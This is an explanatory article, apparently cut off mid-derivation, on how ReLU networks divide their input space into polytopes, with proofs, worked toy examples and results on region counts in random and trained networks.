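# Linear regions of ReLU networks: polytopes in random and trained networks

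## What is a ReLU network, and what are its linear regions?

A ReLU network is a neural network whose units apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The network divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions, or polytopes. Within each region, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the weights and constant stay the same throughout the region. Since the early 2010s, researchers have counted these regions to gauge how complicated a function a network can represent. Some have also proposed using them to work out what a trained network has learned.

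### Neurons, layers and the forward pass

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. For an image, the inputs are the brightnesses of the pixels. Each picture of a handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test collection, has 784 pixels, so a network that classifies these pictures takes in 784 numbers. If each number gets its own axis, every possible picture is a point in a space with 784 axes, called the input space. Nobody can visualise a space with that many axes, but with only two inputs, x and y, the input space is an ordinary plane, which is enough to show most of the important ideas.

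A neuron multiplies each input by a number called its weight, adds up the products, and adds another number called the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, z. The neuron then applies ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). The neuron is on, or active, when z is positive, and off otherwise. A layer is a group of neurons that all receive the same inputs. The outputs of the first layer are the inputs to the second, and so on to the last layer, which usually has no ReLU. Running one input through all the layers in order is called a forward pass.

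Every step in this procedure except the ReLU is an affine map, meaning a linear map followed by the addition of a constant, such as 2x + 3. Applying one affine map after another gives another affine map, so a network without its nonlinear functions would be equivalent to a single affine map, however many layers it had (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*). A deep ReLU network can do more than that only because its neurons switch on and off.

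### Three neurons, seven pieces

A first-layer neuron with pre-activation 3y − 5 splits the input plane along the horizontal line y = 5/3, where the pre-activation is zero. Below the line the pre-activation is negative, so the neuron outputs zero. Above the line the output grows in proportion to the distance from it. Each of the other neurons in the layer has its own line, with its weights setting the tilt and its bias shifting the line. With three inputs the line becomes a plane, and with 784 it becomes a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it.

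Huchette and colleagues give an example with three such neurons, whose pre-activations are:

- α: 2.3x − 1.9y + 0.6
- β: −0.9x − 0.7y + 4.8
- γ: 3y − 5

The first line cuts the plane into two pieces. The second crosses the first and cuts both pieces, which makes four. The third crosses the other two at different points, which divide it into three stretches. Each stretch cuts one existing piece in two, so the total rises to seven. The same count holds for any three lines in general position, meaning that no two are parallel and the three do not all meet at one point.

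Suppose now that the last layer simply adds up the outputs of the three neurons. The network then has one formula for each piece:

| α | β | γ | An input (x, y) in the piece | Output of the network in the piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | (2, 2) | 1.4x + 0.4y + 0.4 |
| on | on | off | (1, 1) | 1.4x − 2.6y + 5.4 |
| on | off | on | (5, 2) | 2.3x + 1.1y − 4.4 |
| on | off | off | (5, 1) | 2.3x − 1.9y + 0.6 |
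| off | on | on | (1, 2) | −0.9x + 2.3y − 0.2 |
| off | on | off | (−1, 1) | −0.9x − 0.7y + 4.8 |
| off | off | on | (2, 5) | 3y − 5 |

For the input (1, 1), the pre-activations are 1.0, 3.2 and −2. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the sum is 4.2, which matches the formula in the second row. The formulas in the first two rows differ by 3y − 5, the pre-activation of the one neuron that switches between them. This difference is zero on the line where the neuron switches, so the output is continuous there even though its slope changes.

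Three neurons that can each be on or off have eight possible combinations, but the table has only seven rows because no input turns all three off. When γ is off, β is off only where x is above 4, and α is off only where x is below 1.2. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) also notes that the geometry of the lines rules out some combinations in its own toy network.

### Patterns and regions

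An activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. At (1, 1) the pattern is on, on, off. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern, so the region containing (1, 1) consists of every point on the "on" side of the lines for α and β and on the "off" side of the line for γ.

Every such region is a polytope, which is the set of all points that satisfy a finite number of linear inequalities. A triangle, for instance, is a polytope defined by three inequalities. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, use the word only for bounded sets, while Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, also use it for unbounded ones. The broader definition is more convenient for neural networks because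 their regions can be unbounded. Of the seven regions in the example, only the triangle where all three neurons are on is bounded.

A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network's output follows one affine formula. All seven formulas in the table are different, so each activation region there is also a linear region. But an activation region can be only part of a linear region, as in a small network given by Stargalla and colleagues. It has two inputs, two hidden layers (layers before the output) of three neurons each, and no biases. Seven activation patterns occur, but two of them occur only on the x-axis, on either side of the origin, so only five activation regions have any area. The output follows only three formulas: 0, −x and −y. Three of the five regions share the formula −y and together form one linear region, a wedge that fills 225 degrees around the origin.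 The wedge is not convex, because a straight line between two of its points can leave it and come back.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that activation regions are always convex. They also show that each linear region consists of one or more activation regions, up to the boundaries, and that for typical weights the number of linear regions is very similar to the number of activation regions.

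Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of "linear region" in common use, no two of them equivalent, and traced several small errors in published work to confusion between them. Huchette and colleagues define a linear region as a set of inputs that activate the same neurons, which is an activation region as defined above.

### One input and the whole partition

A forward pass identifies the polytope that contains one input. Running the example network on (1, 1) gives one row of the table and no information about the other six. The partition is the division of the whole input space into activation regions. In the example, the six weights and three biases of the first layer fully determine it, so changing the weights can move the region boundaries, while changing the input only moves a point within the same partition.

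A network with many layers also has exactly one partition for each setting of its weights and biases. Later layers cut up the pieces made by earlier layers, along boundaries that bend from one piece to the next.

Ten thousand test images can land in at most ten thousand polytopes, and a large network may have vastly more. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* interprets trained networks region by region, using the activation patterns that occur in the training data, which are far fewer than all the patterns the network can produce. A statement about "the polytopes of a network" may therefore refer to the entire partition or just the small part that real data reach, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

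### Random weights and trained weights

Before training, a network's weights need starting values, which programmers normally draw at random. This is called random initialisation. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, followed a common recipe, drawing each weight independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. For a first-layer neuron that reads all 784 pixels of a digit, a typical weight is then about 0.05 in size. They drew the biases from a much narrower bell curve, with variance 10⁻⁶, to keep them slightly away from zero, because regions collapse when every bias is exactly zero.

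Training changes these numbers. The network processes examples with known answers, a loss function measures how far its outputs are from those answers, and a form of gradient descent adjusts each weight and bias slightly to reduce the loss. After many thousands of these adjustments, Hanin and Rolnick's networks classified 95 to 98 percent of unseen digits correctly. Each adjustment also shifts and tilts the walls a little, so training alters both the partition and the affine formulas on its pieces.

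The walls exist before training, though. Three lines with random tilts and positions cut the plane into seven pieces, just as three carefully chosen lines can. There are exceptions, such as a network with all its weights and biases set to zero, which has a single region. Drawing the weights and biases at random from a bell curve has no chance of producing that network.

### From counting regions to reading them

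Nair and Hinton (2010) described this geometry in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, one of the papers that made the case for ReLU. For data on the surface of a sphere and units without biases, they described each unit as a plane through the sphere's centre. N such units can cut the surface into as many as 2^N regions (if the sphere has at least N dimensions), with a different linear model in each. In 2013 Razvan Pascanu, Guido Montúfar and Yoshua Bengio began to count the regions of deep networks and compare them with those of shallow networks. The number of regions became a standard measure of what a network can express, on the intuition that more regions allow more complicated functions.

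Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, studied the content of the patterns rather than their number. They took networks trained on MNIST and recorded which neurons in the last hidden layer were on for each image, as a string of ones and zeros, discarding the actual values. They then classified the 10,000 test digits by looking up the most similar strings. For a ReLU network this produced 158 errors, against 161 for the network's own output, so the on/off states alone carried nearly all the information needed to identify the digit. In two-dimensional maps of the strings, those from a trained layer formed ten clusters, one per digit, while those from the same layer of an untrained network showed no structure. This comparison was judged by eye, and the untrained first hidden layer did show some structure.

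*The Sign Code* (2026), which continues work on patterns as codes, claims that the signs of a network's pre-activations carry sufficient information and dominate its behaviour when researchers intervene on them.

In 2022, Black and colleagues brought the regions into interpretability research, which tries to explain what a network has learned by examining its inner workings, with an approach called the polytope lens. Much of this research looks for feature directions. It treats a layer's outputs as a point in an activation space, with one axis per neuron, and assumes that certain directions in that space each represent one concept, such as dog noses. Black and colleagues argued that a direction's effect on later layers can change when neurons there switch on or off, and they proposed polytopes, or groups of neighbouring polytopes, as better units of explanation. They then tested predictions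 about trained networks based on this proposal.

On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, one commenter on *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* agreed that every operation of a ReLU network manipulates polytopes. The commenter noted in passing that this includes a randomly initialised network, but thought the claim that needed support was that polytopes are a more natural way to figure out what a network is doing. The point about random networks is awkward for the proposal, because a property that every ReLU network has by construction cannot by itself be a sign of learning.

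The usual remedy is to take the same measurement on a randomly initialised network of the same architecture, as an untrained control. In *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Raghu, Poole and colleagues called random initialisation a natural baseline for judging the effects of training, and the blank map of Srivastava and colleagues is an early example of such a control. An untrained network has polytopes too, so what can we learn about a trained network from its polytopes?

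## Why does every ReLU network divide its input space into polytopes?

For any single input, applying ReLU multiplies each pre-activation by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. If we know which neurons are on, we can replace every ReLU with these constants, which leaves a chain of affine maps that is itself affine. The same affine map applies to every input that turns the same neurons on, and those inputs are the solutions of a list of linear inequalities.

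### The proof

Take a fully connected network, in which every neuron reads all the outputs of the layer before it. Write x for the input, as a column of numbers. Layer k has a weight matrix Wₖ, with one row for each neuron, and a column of biases bₖ. If vₖ₋₁ stands for the outputs of the previous layer, and v₀ for the input itself, then layer k computes

zₖ = Wₖvₖ₋₁ + bₖ and vₖ = ReLU(zₖ).

Any activation pattern, even one that no input produces, can be written as one diagonal matrix Dₖ for each layer k. Each diagonal entry is 1 if the pattern has the corresponding neuron on and 0 if it has it off.

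The proof goes through the network one layer at a time and shows two things at each layer k. First, the inputs that follow the chosen pattern in layers 1 to k form a convex polytope Rₖ, which may be empty. Second, for every input x in Rₖ, the layer's output is the same affine function of x, vₖ = Aₖx + cₖ.

Before the first layer, the pattern has imposed no conditions, so R₀ is the whole input space and v₀ is x.

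Suppose both statements hold for layer k − 1. For inputs in Rₖ₋₁, substituting the formula for vₖ₋₁ gives

zₖ = WₖAₖ₋₁x + Wₖcₖ₋₁ + bₖ,

which is affine in x. The pre-activation of each neuron in layer k therefore has the form g·x + s, where g is a fixed list of slopes and s is a fixed number. If the pattern has the neuron on, the input must satisfy g·x + s > 0. If the pattern has it off, the input must satisfy g·x + s ≤ 0. Either way, the neuron adds one linear inequality to the list that defines Rₖ₋₁. The longer list defines Rₖ, which is a polytope because the list is still finite.

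Within Rₖ every neuron in the layer has the state that the pattern prescribes, so applying ReLU is the same as multiplying by Dₖ. The layer's output is then Dₖzₖ, which is affine in x, with

Aₖ = DₖWₖAₖ₋₁ and cₖ = Dₖ(Wₖcₖ₋₁ + bₖ).

Both statements now hold for layer k, and the same step carries them to the end of the network.

The polytope is convex because the set of points satisfying each inequality is convex. Along a straight line between two points, g·x + s changes at a constant rate, so it stays between its values at the two ends. If both ends satisfy the inequality, so does every point between them.

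For a network with two hidden layers and an output layer without ReLU, the formula on one region is

output = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

Huchette and colleagues give the general version, in which the input is multiplied by all the matrices and each bias by the matrices that come after it. Every input has exactly one activation pattern, so the polytopes cover the whole space without overlapping. A network with N neurons has at most 2^N patterns, and therefore at most 2^N polytopes.

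Huchette and colleagues also describe a second way to reach this result. They treat the outputs of all the neurons as extra coordinates alside the input. In this larger space, a pattern imposes one equation and one inequality on each neuron, which together define a polytope. Projecting it back onto the input coordinates gives another polytope, because projection preserves flat sides. Optimisation software can work directly with the larger description, and researchers use this to check properties of trained networks with integer programming.

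Neither argument depends on the values of the weights, so the regions are polytopes and the output is affine on each of them whether the weights are random, trained or chosen by hand to make the network behave as badly as possible. The weights determine which patterns occur, where the walls stand and what the formulas are.

The proof also extends beyond fully connected networks. A convolutional layer is an affine map in which many weights are equal or zero. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, adds one more affine term. Hanin and Rolnick use the same induction for any activation function made of straight pieces. The proof does not directly apply to attention, normalisation or smooth activation functions.

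### A network with a bent boundary

The smallest networks with more than one layer already show most of what can happen. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
- output = ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂)

Neurons 1 and 2 form the first layer. Their boundaries are the two axes of the plane, so the first layer divides the plane into four regions, the quadrants. Neuron 3 is the only neuron in the second layer, and its pre-activation has a different formula in each quadrant. In the upper right, where both first-layer neurons are on, the formula is 1 − x₁ − x₂. In the upper left, h₁ is zero and the formula is 1 − x₂. In the lower right, h₂ is zero and the formula is 1 − x₁. In the lower left, both h₁ and h₂ are zero, so the pre-activation is 1 everywhere.

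| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ |
| on | on | off | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 0 |
| off | on | on | x₁ ≤ 0, 0 < x₂ < 1 | 1 − x₂ |
| off | on | off | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 1 | 0 |
| on | off | on | 0 < x₁ < 1, x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 − x₁ |
| on | off | off | x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| off | off | on | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 |

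The eighth pattern, with all three neurons off, is impossible because it would need an input in the lower left quadrant that satisfies 1 ≤ 0. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that the inputs with a given pattern form a polytope, and the empty set is a polytope.

The matrices give the same formulas. The first weight matrix is the identity, which leaves the input unchanged, and the second is the row (−1, −1). At (0.2, 0.3) all three neurons are on, so every diagonal entry is 1, the matrix product is (−1, −1), and the output is 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. At (−1, 0.3) neuron 1 is off, so its diagonal entry is 0. This makes the first slope 0, so the product is (0, −1) and the output is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

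The boundary of neuron 3 runs from the far left along the line x₂ = 1. At (0, 1) it meets the line x₁ = 0, where neuron 1 switches on, and turns 45 degrees downwards. It then runs diagonally to (1, 0), where it meets the boundary of neuron 2, turns another 45 degrees and continues down along x₁ = 1. It never enters the lower left quadrant. This boundary is a bent hyperplane, which is flat inside each region of the earlier layer and bends only where it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary. The bend depends on the weight that connects the two neurons. When neuron 1 switches on, the slopes of neuron 3's pre-activation change from (0, −1) to (−1, −1). The difference is the connecting weight, −1, times the slopes of neuron 1, (1, 0). If that weight were zero, the boundary would not bend there.

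The network outputs 0 on three of its seven activation regions. These three regions touch one another, so they merge into a single linear region, which leaves five linear regions. The merged region is not convex, because it contains (−3, 2) and (2, −3) but not their midpoint (−0.5, −0.5), where the output is 1. It is also exactly the set of inputs that turn neuron 3 off, so the inputs that turn off a single neuron in a later layer need not form a convex set. Convexity is only guaranteed when the states of all the neurons are fixed.

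A bent hyperplane can also be disconnected, as Gaines and Bi (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. For instance, if h₂ in the example were ReLU(−x₁), the pre-activation of neuron 3 would be 1 − |x₁|, and its boundary would be two parallel lines, x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1. Gaines and Bi also draw a network in which the boundary of a second-layer neuron is a closed ring of six segments that cuts through six of the seven regions made by three first-layer neurons.

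### What holds for all weights and what holds for almost all

Hanin and Rolnick set out the general facts in four lemmas. Lemma 1 is that activation regions are convex, whatever the weights and biases.

According to Lemma 2, the activation regions are the connected pieces that remain after removing from the input space every point where some neuron's pre-activation is zero. No pre-activation can change sign inside a piece, since a continuous function would have to pass through zero, so the whole piece has one activation pattern. Two separate pieces cannot share a pattern, because each region is convex and therefore connected. Anyone who can draw the boundaries can therefore count the regions by counting the pieces. This lemma also holds for every setting of the weights.

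By Lemma 3, a network never has more linear regions than activation regions, since each linear region is made up of one or more activation regions. Hanin and Rolnick state this for all weights, but it can fail under their definitions. They count a neuron as on when its pre-activation is strictly positive and as off when it is strictly negative, so an input that gives any neuron a pre-activation of exactly zero belongs to no activation region. If all the weights and biases are zero, every pre-activation is zero, so the network has no activation regions, but its output is always zero and so has one linear region. The inequality holds for all weights if zero counts as off, as it does in the proof here.

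Lemma 4 describes neuron boundaries as bent hyperplanes. A first-layer neuron's boundary is a hyperplane. Within each region of the earlier layers, a later neuron's boundary lies along a single hyperplane, if it enters the region at all. The lemma holds for all weights and biases except a set of measure zero, which has no volume in the space of all possible settings, just as a line has no area in a plane. Weights and biases drawn from a bell curve therefore have probability zero of landing in that set.

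In the lower left quadrant of the example, the pre-activation of neuron 3 is constant and equal to its bias, 1, so the neuron has no boundary there. An exception would arise if the bias were exactly 0. The pre-activation would then be zero throughout the quadrant, so the boundary would fill the whole quadrant instead of being a line.

Activation regions and linear regions usually match because, with probability one, two different activation patterns give different slopes if each has at least one neuron on in every layer. Hanin and Rolnick show that the slope of the output is a sum over the paths from input to output on which every neuron is on, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Two such patterns have different sets of these paths, so their sums are equal only if the weights satisfy a particular polynomial equation, which randomly drawn weights almost never do. In the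 example, the three regions with at least one neuron on in each layer have slopes (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). In each of the other four regions, a whole layer is off and the slope is zero.

Gaines and Bi show that, for all weights outside a set of measure zero, the average number of neighbours of a region is at most twice the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. The example has seven regions and nine stretches of wall, each shared by two regions, so the average is 18/7, or about 2.6, below the limit of 4 for two inputs. The limit applies to both trained and untrained networks, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

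Training changes a network's random initial weights and biases, so the "probability one" statements may not hold afterwards. In their paper on the complexity of linear regions, Hanin and Rolnick make assumptions that require the weights and biases to have a smooth spread of possible values. They consider it reasonable to expect these assumptions to hold during training, but do not prove it. Networks built by hand, or simplified by setting many weights to exactly zero, can easily fall into the exceptional set.

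### When the partition degenerates

A network whose weights are all zero has a single region whatever its biases are, because the inputs cannot affect any neuron.

Networks with no biases are a more important case, because programmers commonly start training with every bias at zero. In such a network, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies every pre-activation by the same number and changes no signs. Hanin and Rolnick conclude that if a point belongs to a region, so does the entire ray from the origin through that point. Every region is therefore a cone with its tip at the origin. Removing the bias from the example leaves ReLU(−h₁ − h₂), which is zero everywhere. Its activation regions are the four quadrants, and they form one linear region. In the lower left quadrant, the pre-activation of neuron 3 is now zero, which is the exception to Lemma 4 described earlier. This exception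 occurs in any network without biases wherever an entire layer is off.

Hanin and Rolnick prove that setting all the biases to zero never increases the number of activation regions. In the example, the number drops from seven to four. They also show that multiplying every bias by the same positive number enlarges or shrinks the partition without changing its shape. If the bias in the example were 2, the bent boundary would cross the axes at 2, and the output at (0.4, 0.6) would be 1, twice the original network's output at (0.2, 0.3).

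When a whole layer is off throughout a region, the next layer receives only zeros, so the network's output is constant there. In the example, the first layer is off in the lower left quadrant, where the output is always 1. The second layer is off in three regions, where the output is always 0. These three regions merge into one linear region, although each has a different first-layer pattern. In wide networks with random weights, a whole layer is very rarely off at any given input. If the weights and biases are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, each neuron is off with probability one half, so a layer of 64 neurons is entirely off with a probability of about 5 in 10²⁰.

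### The distance to the nearest boundary

Since an activation region is a polytope, the distance from an input to its nearest wall has a simple formula. Within the region, each neuron's pre-activation is g·x + s. The distance from x to the hyperplane where this expression is zero is |g·x + s| divided by the length of g. The distance to the edge of the region is the smallest of these values:

distance = minimum over all neurons of |pre-activation| / length of its gradient.

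The gradient g is the list of slopes with respect to the network's input. A neuron whose gradient is zero has no wall in the region, so we leave it out of the minimum.

The distance from (0.2, 0.3) to each neuron's boundary is the neuron's pre-activation divided by the length of its gradient. This is 0.2/1 = 0.2 for neuron 1, 0.3 for neuron 2, and 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35 for neuron 3, whose gradient is (−1, −1). The nearest boundary is therefore 0.2 away, at (0, 0.3), where neuron 1 switches off.

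This formula, which Hanin and Rolnick give for the distance to the boundary of a linear region, actually measures the distance to the boundary of an activation region, which can be much closer. At (0.1, 3) the formula gives 0.1, the distance to the vertical axis. Neuron 1 switches there, but neuron 3 is off on both sides, so the output stays at 0 and the linear region continues. The linear region's boundary is about 2.0 away, at (0, 1). Hanin and Rolnick prove in the same paper that, with probability one, a neuron that switches changes the slope of the output only where it is connected to the output by a path of neurons that are all on. Neuron 1 has no such path on the vertical axis above (0, 1).

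They also suggest the distance as a rough guide to how far an input is from an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the network classifies differently. They reason that two inputs in the same linear region are unlikely to get different labels. The guide is only rough because an affine function can cross a decision threshold inside a region. If the example network answered "yes" whenever its output was above 0.45, an input at (0.2, 0.3) would need to move only about 0.035 to change the answer, much less than the distance of 0.2.

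*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses a similar ratio but divides the pre-activation by the length of the neuron's own weight vector, which gives a distance in the space of the layer's inputs. This can differ from the distance in the network's input space. At (−1, 0.3), neuron 3 has a pre-activation of 0.7 and a weight vector of length √2, so its distance in the layer's space is about 0.49. In the input plane, its boundary is the line x₂ = 1, which is 0.7 away. To turn layer distances into a guarantee about inputs, the paper bounds how much each layer can stretch a small ball of inputs. In a network with residual connections, each layer stretches the ball by a factor of at most 1 + α, where α is the largest factor by which any of the weight matrices can stretch a vector.

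### The same partition as a maximum of affine functions

A second description of ReLU networks comes from the theory of splines, which are functions assembled from simple pieces. Fitting a spline is usually awkward because one has to choose both the formulas and the places where the pieces meet. A max-affine spline avoids the second choice. It is the largest of a finite list of affine functions,

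f(x) = max(a₁·x + c₁, a₂·x + c₂, …, aᵣ·x + cᵣ),

so each formula applies wherever it gives the largest value, and the formulas themselves determine the pieces.

A ReLU neuron outputs the larger of 0 and w·v + b, so it is a max-affine spline with two entries in its list. In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) call a layer of such neurons a max-affine spline operator and prove that a ReLU network is a composition of these operators, one per layer. Whichever entry is larger determines whether the neuron has a 0 or a 1 on the diagonal of Dₖ, so the two descriptions give the same regions and the same formulas. The spline description also covers max-pooling, an operation in image networks that outputs the largest of several numbers, by using a longer list.

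A max-affine spline is always convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. A deep network usually is not, even though each of its layers is, and Balestriero and Baraniuk trace the difference to negative weights after the first layer. If all the later weights are zero or positive, the whole ReLU network is a single max-affine spline for each output. Reversing the signs in neuron 3 of the example gives ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which is equal to

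max(0, x₁ − 1, x₂ − 1, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The boundaries have not moved, and there are still seven activation regions. But there are now four linear regions instead of five, and the region where the output is zero is convex. So two networks can have the same activation regions but different linear regions.

Balestriero and Baraniuk interpret the affine formula of a classifier as a set of templates that the network compares with the image. In each region, every class has its own template, which is a row of slopes. The network multiplies the image by each row, adds a constant, and picks the class with the highest score. The slopes are the product of the weight matrices and the 0/1 matrices, which exists for any weights, so a randomly initialised classifier also has a template for every class in every region. Evidence of learning would have to come from what the templates contain.

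## How many polytopes does a randomly initialised network have, and what do they look like?

A network of N neurons has at most 2^N polytopes, and only one if all its weights are zero. To judge whether a random network has many polytopes or few, we first need to know the most it could have with any choice of weights.

### The largest possible number

With one hidden layer, every wall is a complete hyperplane. In the plane, the third line in general position adds three regions, as in the example with three neurons, and the tenth adds ten. Ten lines therefore make 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions. For m hyperplanes in a space of d dimensions, the same argument leads to

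number of regions = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. For ten lines this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. If m is much larger than d, the sum is close to m^d/d!. If m is no larger than d, the sum is exactly 2^m, so every combination of on and off occurs somewhere.

Random hyperplanes are in general position with probability one, so practically every random draw of a one-layer network gives the same number of regions. As Hanin and Rolnick point out, this number therefore has no variance. Trained weights in general position also give that number, so counting regions cannot distinguish a trained one-layer network from an untrained one.

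The number of regions depends heavily on the number of inputs. A first layer of 64 random neurons that takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit as input has fewer hyperplanes than input dimensions, so that layer alone produces all 2^64 activation patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ regions.

Later walls are also flat inside each existing region, so each layer can multiply the number of regions by at most the number the one-layer formula gives. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound. For two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, the factor per layer is 1 + 32 + 496 = 529, so the network has at most 529³, or about 148 million, regions. The cruder ceiling of 2^96 is about 8 × 10²⁸. The paper also cites an early lower bound on the maximum number of regions, which is 135,424 for this architecture.

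### Folding the input line

Matus Telgarsky found in 2015 that depth can produce many regions from few neurons. In his example, which Hanin and Rolnick describe, a network with one input and 3n + 4 neurons has a sawtooth graph with 2^n teeth. With n = 10, 34 neurons produce 1,024 teeth. A single hidden layer of 34 neurons could produce at most 35 straight pieces.

The method is to fold the input line repeatedly. A simplified version for inputs between 0 and 1 needs two neurons per layer:

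fold(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Both halves of the interval produce the same outputs, as if the interval had been folded in the middle and stretched back to its original length. A second layer can apply the same fold to the output of the first. Its second neuron switches where the first fold's output is ½, at x = ¼ and x = ¾, so the graph now has two teeth. The corresponding neuron in the third layer switches four times, giving four teeth, and each further layer doubles the number of teeth again.

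This structure is fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the sawtooth network's weights and biases, the number of linear pieces fell sharply. To see how this can happen in the simplified version, suppose the first fold peaks at 0.95 instead of 1. The second fold then brings the peak down to 0.1 instead of 0, and the next three move it to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The sixth fold can only add a kink where the graph passes through ½, and near this point the graph no longer comes down that far, so it adds no kinks there. The error doubles with every fold because every fold doubles the graph's slope, and the network needs these steep slopes to make so many teeth.

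### Why a random neuron switches only a few times

Along a line of inputs, a neuron switches on or off wherever the weighted sum it computes before adding its bias crosses the negative of that bias. Since the bias is random, the sum has to cross a random value many times for the neuron to switch often. It can only do this if it rises and falls repeatedly over a wide range, which requires it to be steep along much of the line.

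The expected number of switches per unit of length is therefore at most the average steepness of the graph multiplied by the peak of the bias's probability density. If the bias is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, that peak is about 0.40. Hanin and Rolnick draw the weights with variance 2/n, which is called He scaling after Kaiming He. In a network with one input, this makes the average steepness about 1.13, so a neuron switches at most 0.45 times per unit of length on average.

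In a wide network with He scaling, slopes are about equally steep in every layer. Half of the neurons are off on average, which halves the variance of the slope in the next layer, and the factor of 2 in the weight variance offsets this. In the folding network, by contrast, the slope after ten layers is 1,024.

Hanin and Rolnick formalised this reasoning and proved that the average number of linear regions along a line segment in a random network is proportional to the segment's length times the number of neurons. The theorem requires the weights to have a joint probability density, and the biases to have one given all the weights, which rules out biases fixed at zero. For the proportional bounds, they also assume that the weights and biases are independent and that the average size of each neuron's gradient stays below a fixed limit.

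The bounds depend on depth through the limit on the gradients. With He scaling, this limit grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over all the hidden layers. The sum is 0.1 for ten layers of 100 neurons, but 10 for a hundred layers of 10 neurons. The bounds are therefore independent of depth only for networks that are wide compared with their depth. Hanin and Rolnick consider this a mild restriction, since networks with a large sum are too numerically unstable to train well.

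For more than one input, Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(T × number of neurons)^d / d!

if the number of neurons is at least the number of inputs, d. The constant T depends on the limits on the gradients and on the density of the biases. The theorem applies to cubes above a certain size, in networks without shared weights, and it needs limits on all powers of the gradient, not just the average.

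If the network has fewer neurons than inputs, the theorem's bound is 2^N, the total number of on/off patterns possible for N neurons, so it rules nothing out. For example, a network with three layers of 64 neurons has 192 neurons, far fewer than the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The "surprisingly few" in the paper's title therefore applies to networks with few inputs, or to low-dimensional slices through a large input space. Over the whole space of images, even a small network has a very large number of regions.

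The evidence for slices is good. For the whole input space, Hanin and Rolnick argue informally that a network with N neurons and d inputs should average about N^d/d! regions, roughly as many as a single layer of N neurons has. With He scaling, gradients have the same average size in every layer and no preferred direction, so a late neuron's wall should cut the existing regions about as often as a first-layer wall does. For two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and their randomly initialised networks started with about that many. The exact formula for one layer of 96 neurons gives 4,657. These numbers are all far below the 135,424 regions that favourable weights can produce.

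They suspect that depth has more effect on how much the number of polytopes varies between random initialisations than on the average number, but they did not prove this.

Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average distance from an input to the nearest wall is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. Points within a distance ε of a wall form a layer on either side of it, with a volume of about 2ε times the wall's area. The total area of the walls grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so if ε is a small enough constant divided by that number, the layers fill only part of the space, and the points outside them are more than ε from any wall. In an experiment with 10,000 random points per network, the average distance multiplied by the number of neurons was the same for every architecture at initialisation. Individual distances varied widely, however, spanning many orders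 of magnitude in a network with four layers of 16 neurons.

### An exact count along a line

Hanin and Rolnick's bounds contain constants that are hard to calculate. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) derives an explicit formula for networks whose weights and biases all come from normal distributions with mean zero.

Suppose a network has a single input t, each bias has variance β > 0, and each weight has variance γ/n, where n is again the number of inputs to the neuron. He scaling corresponds to γ = 2.

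If we fix the weights and biases of all layers before layer k, the outputs of those layers are known piecewise linear functions of t. A neuron in layer k adds them up with new random weights and bias. On each piece, its pre-activation is a straight line, z(t) = U + Vt, where U and V are jointly normal with mean zero.

The neuron switches between t and t + dt, a very short step, if this line passes through zero there. For a slope v, that happens when z(t) lies in a window of width |v|dt on one side of zero. The probability of landing in the window is its width times the density of z(t) at zero. Averaging over the possible slopes gives a version of the Kac–Rice formula, a standard tool for counting the zeros of random functions:

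expected switches per unit length = (density of z(t) at 0) × (average of |V| when z(t) = 0).

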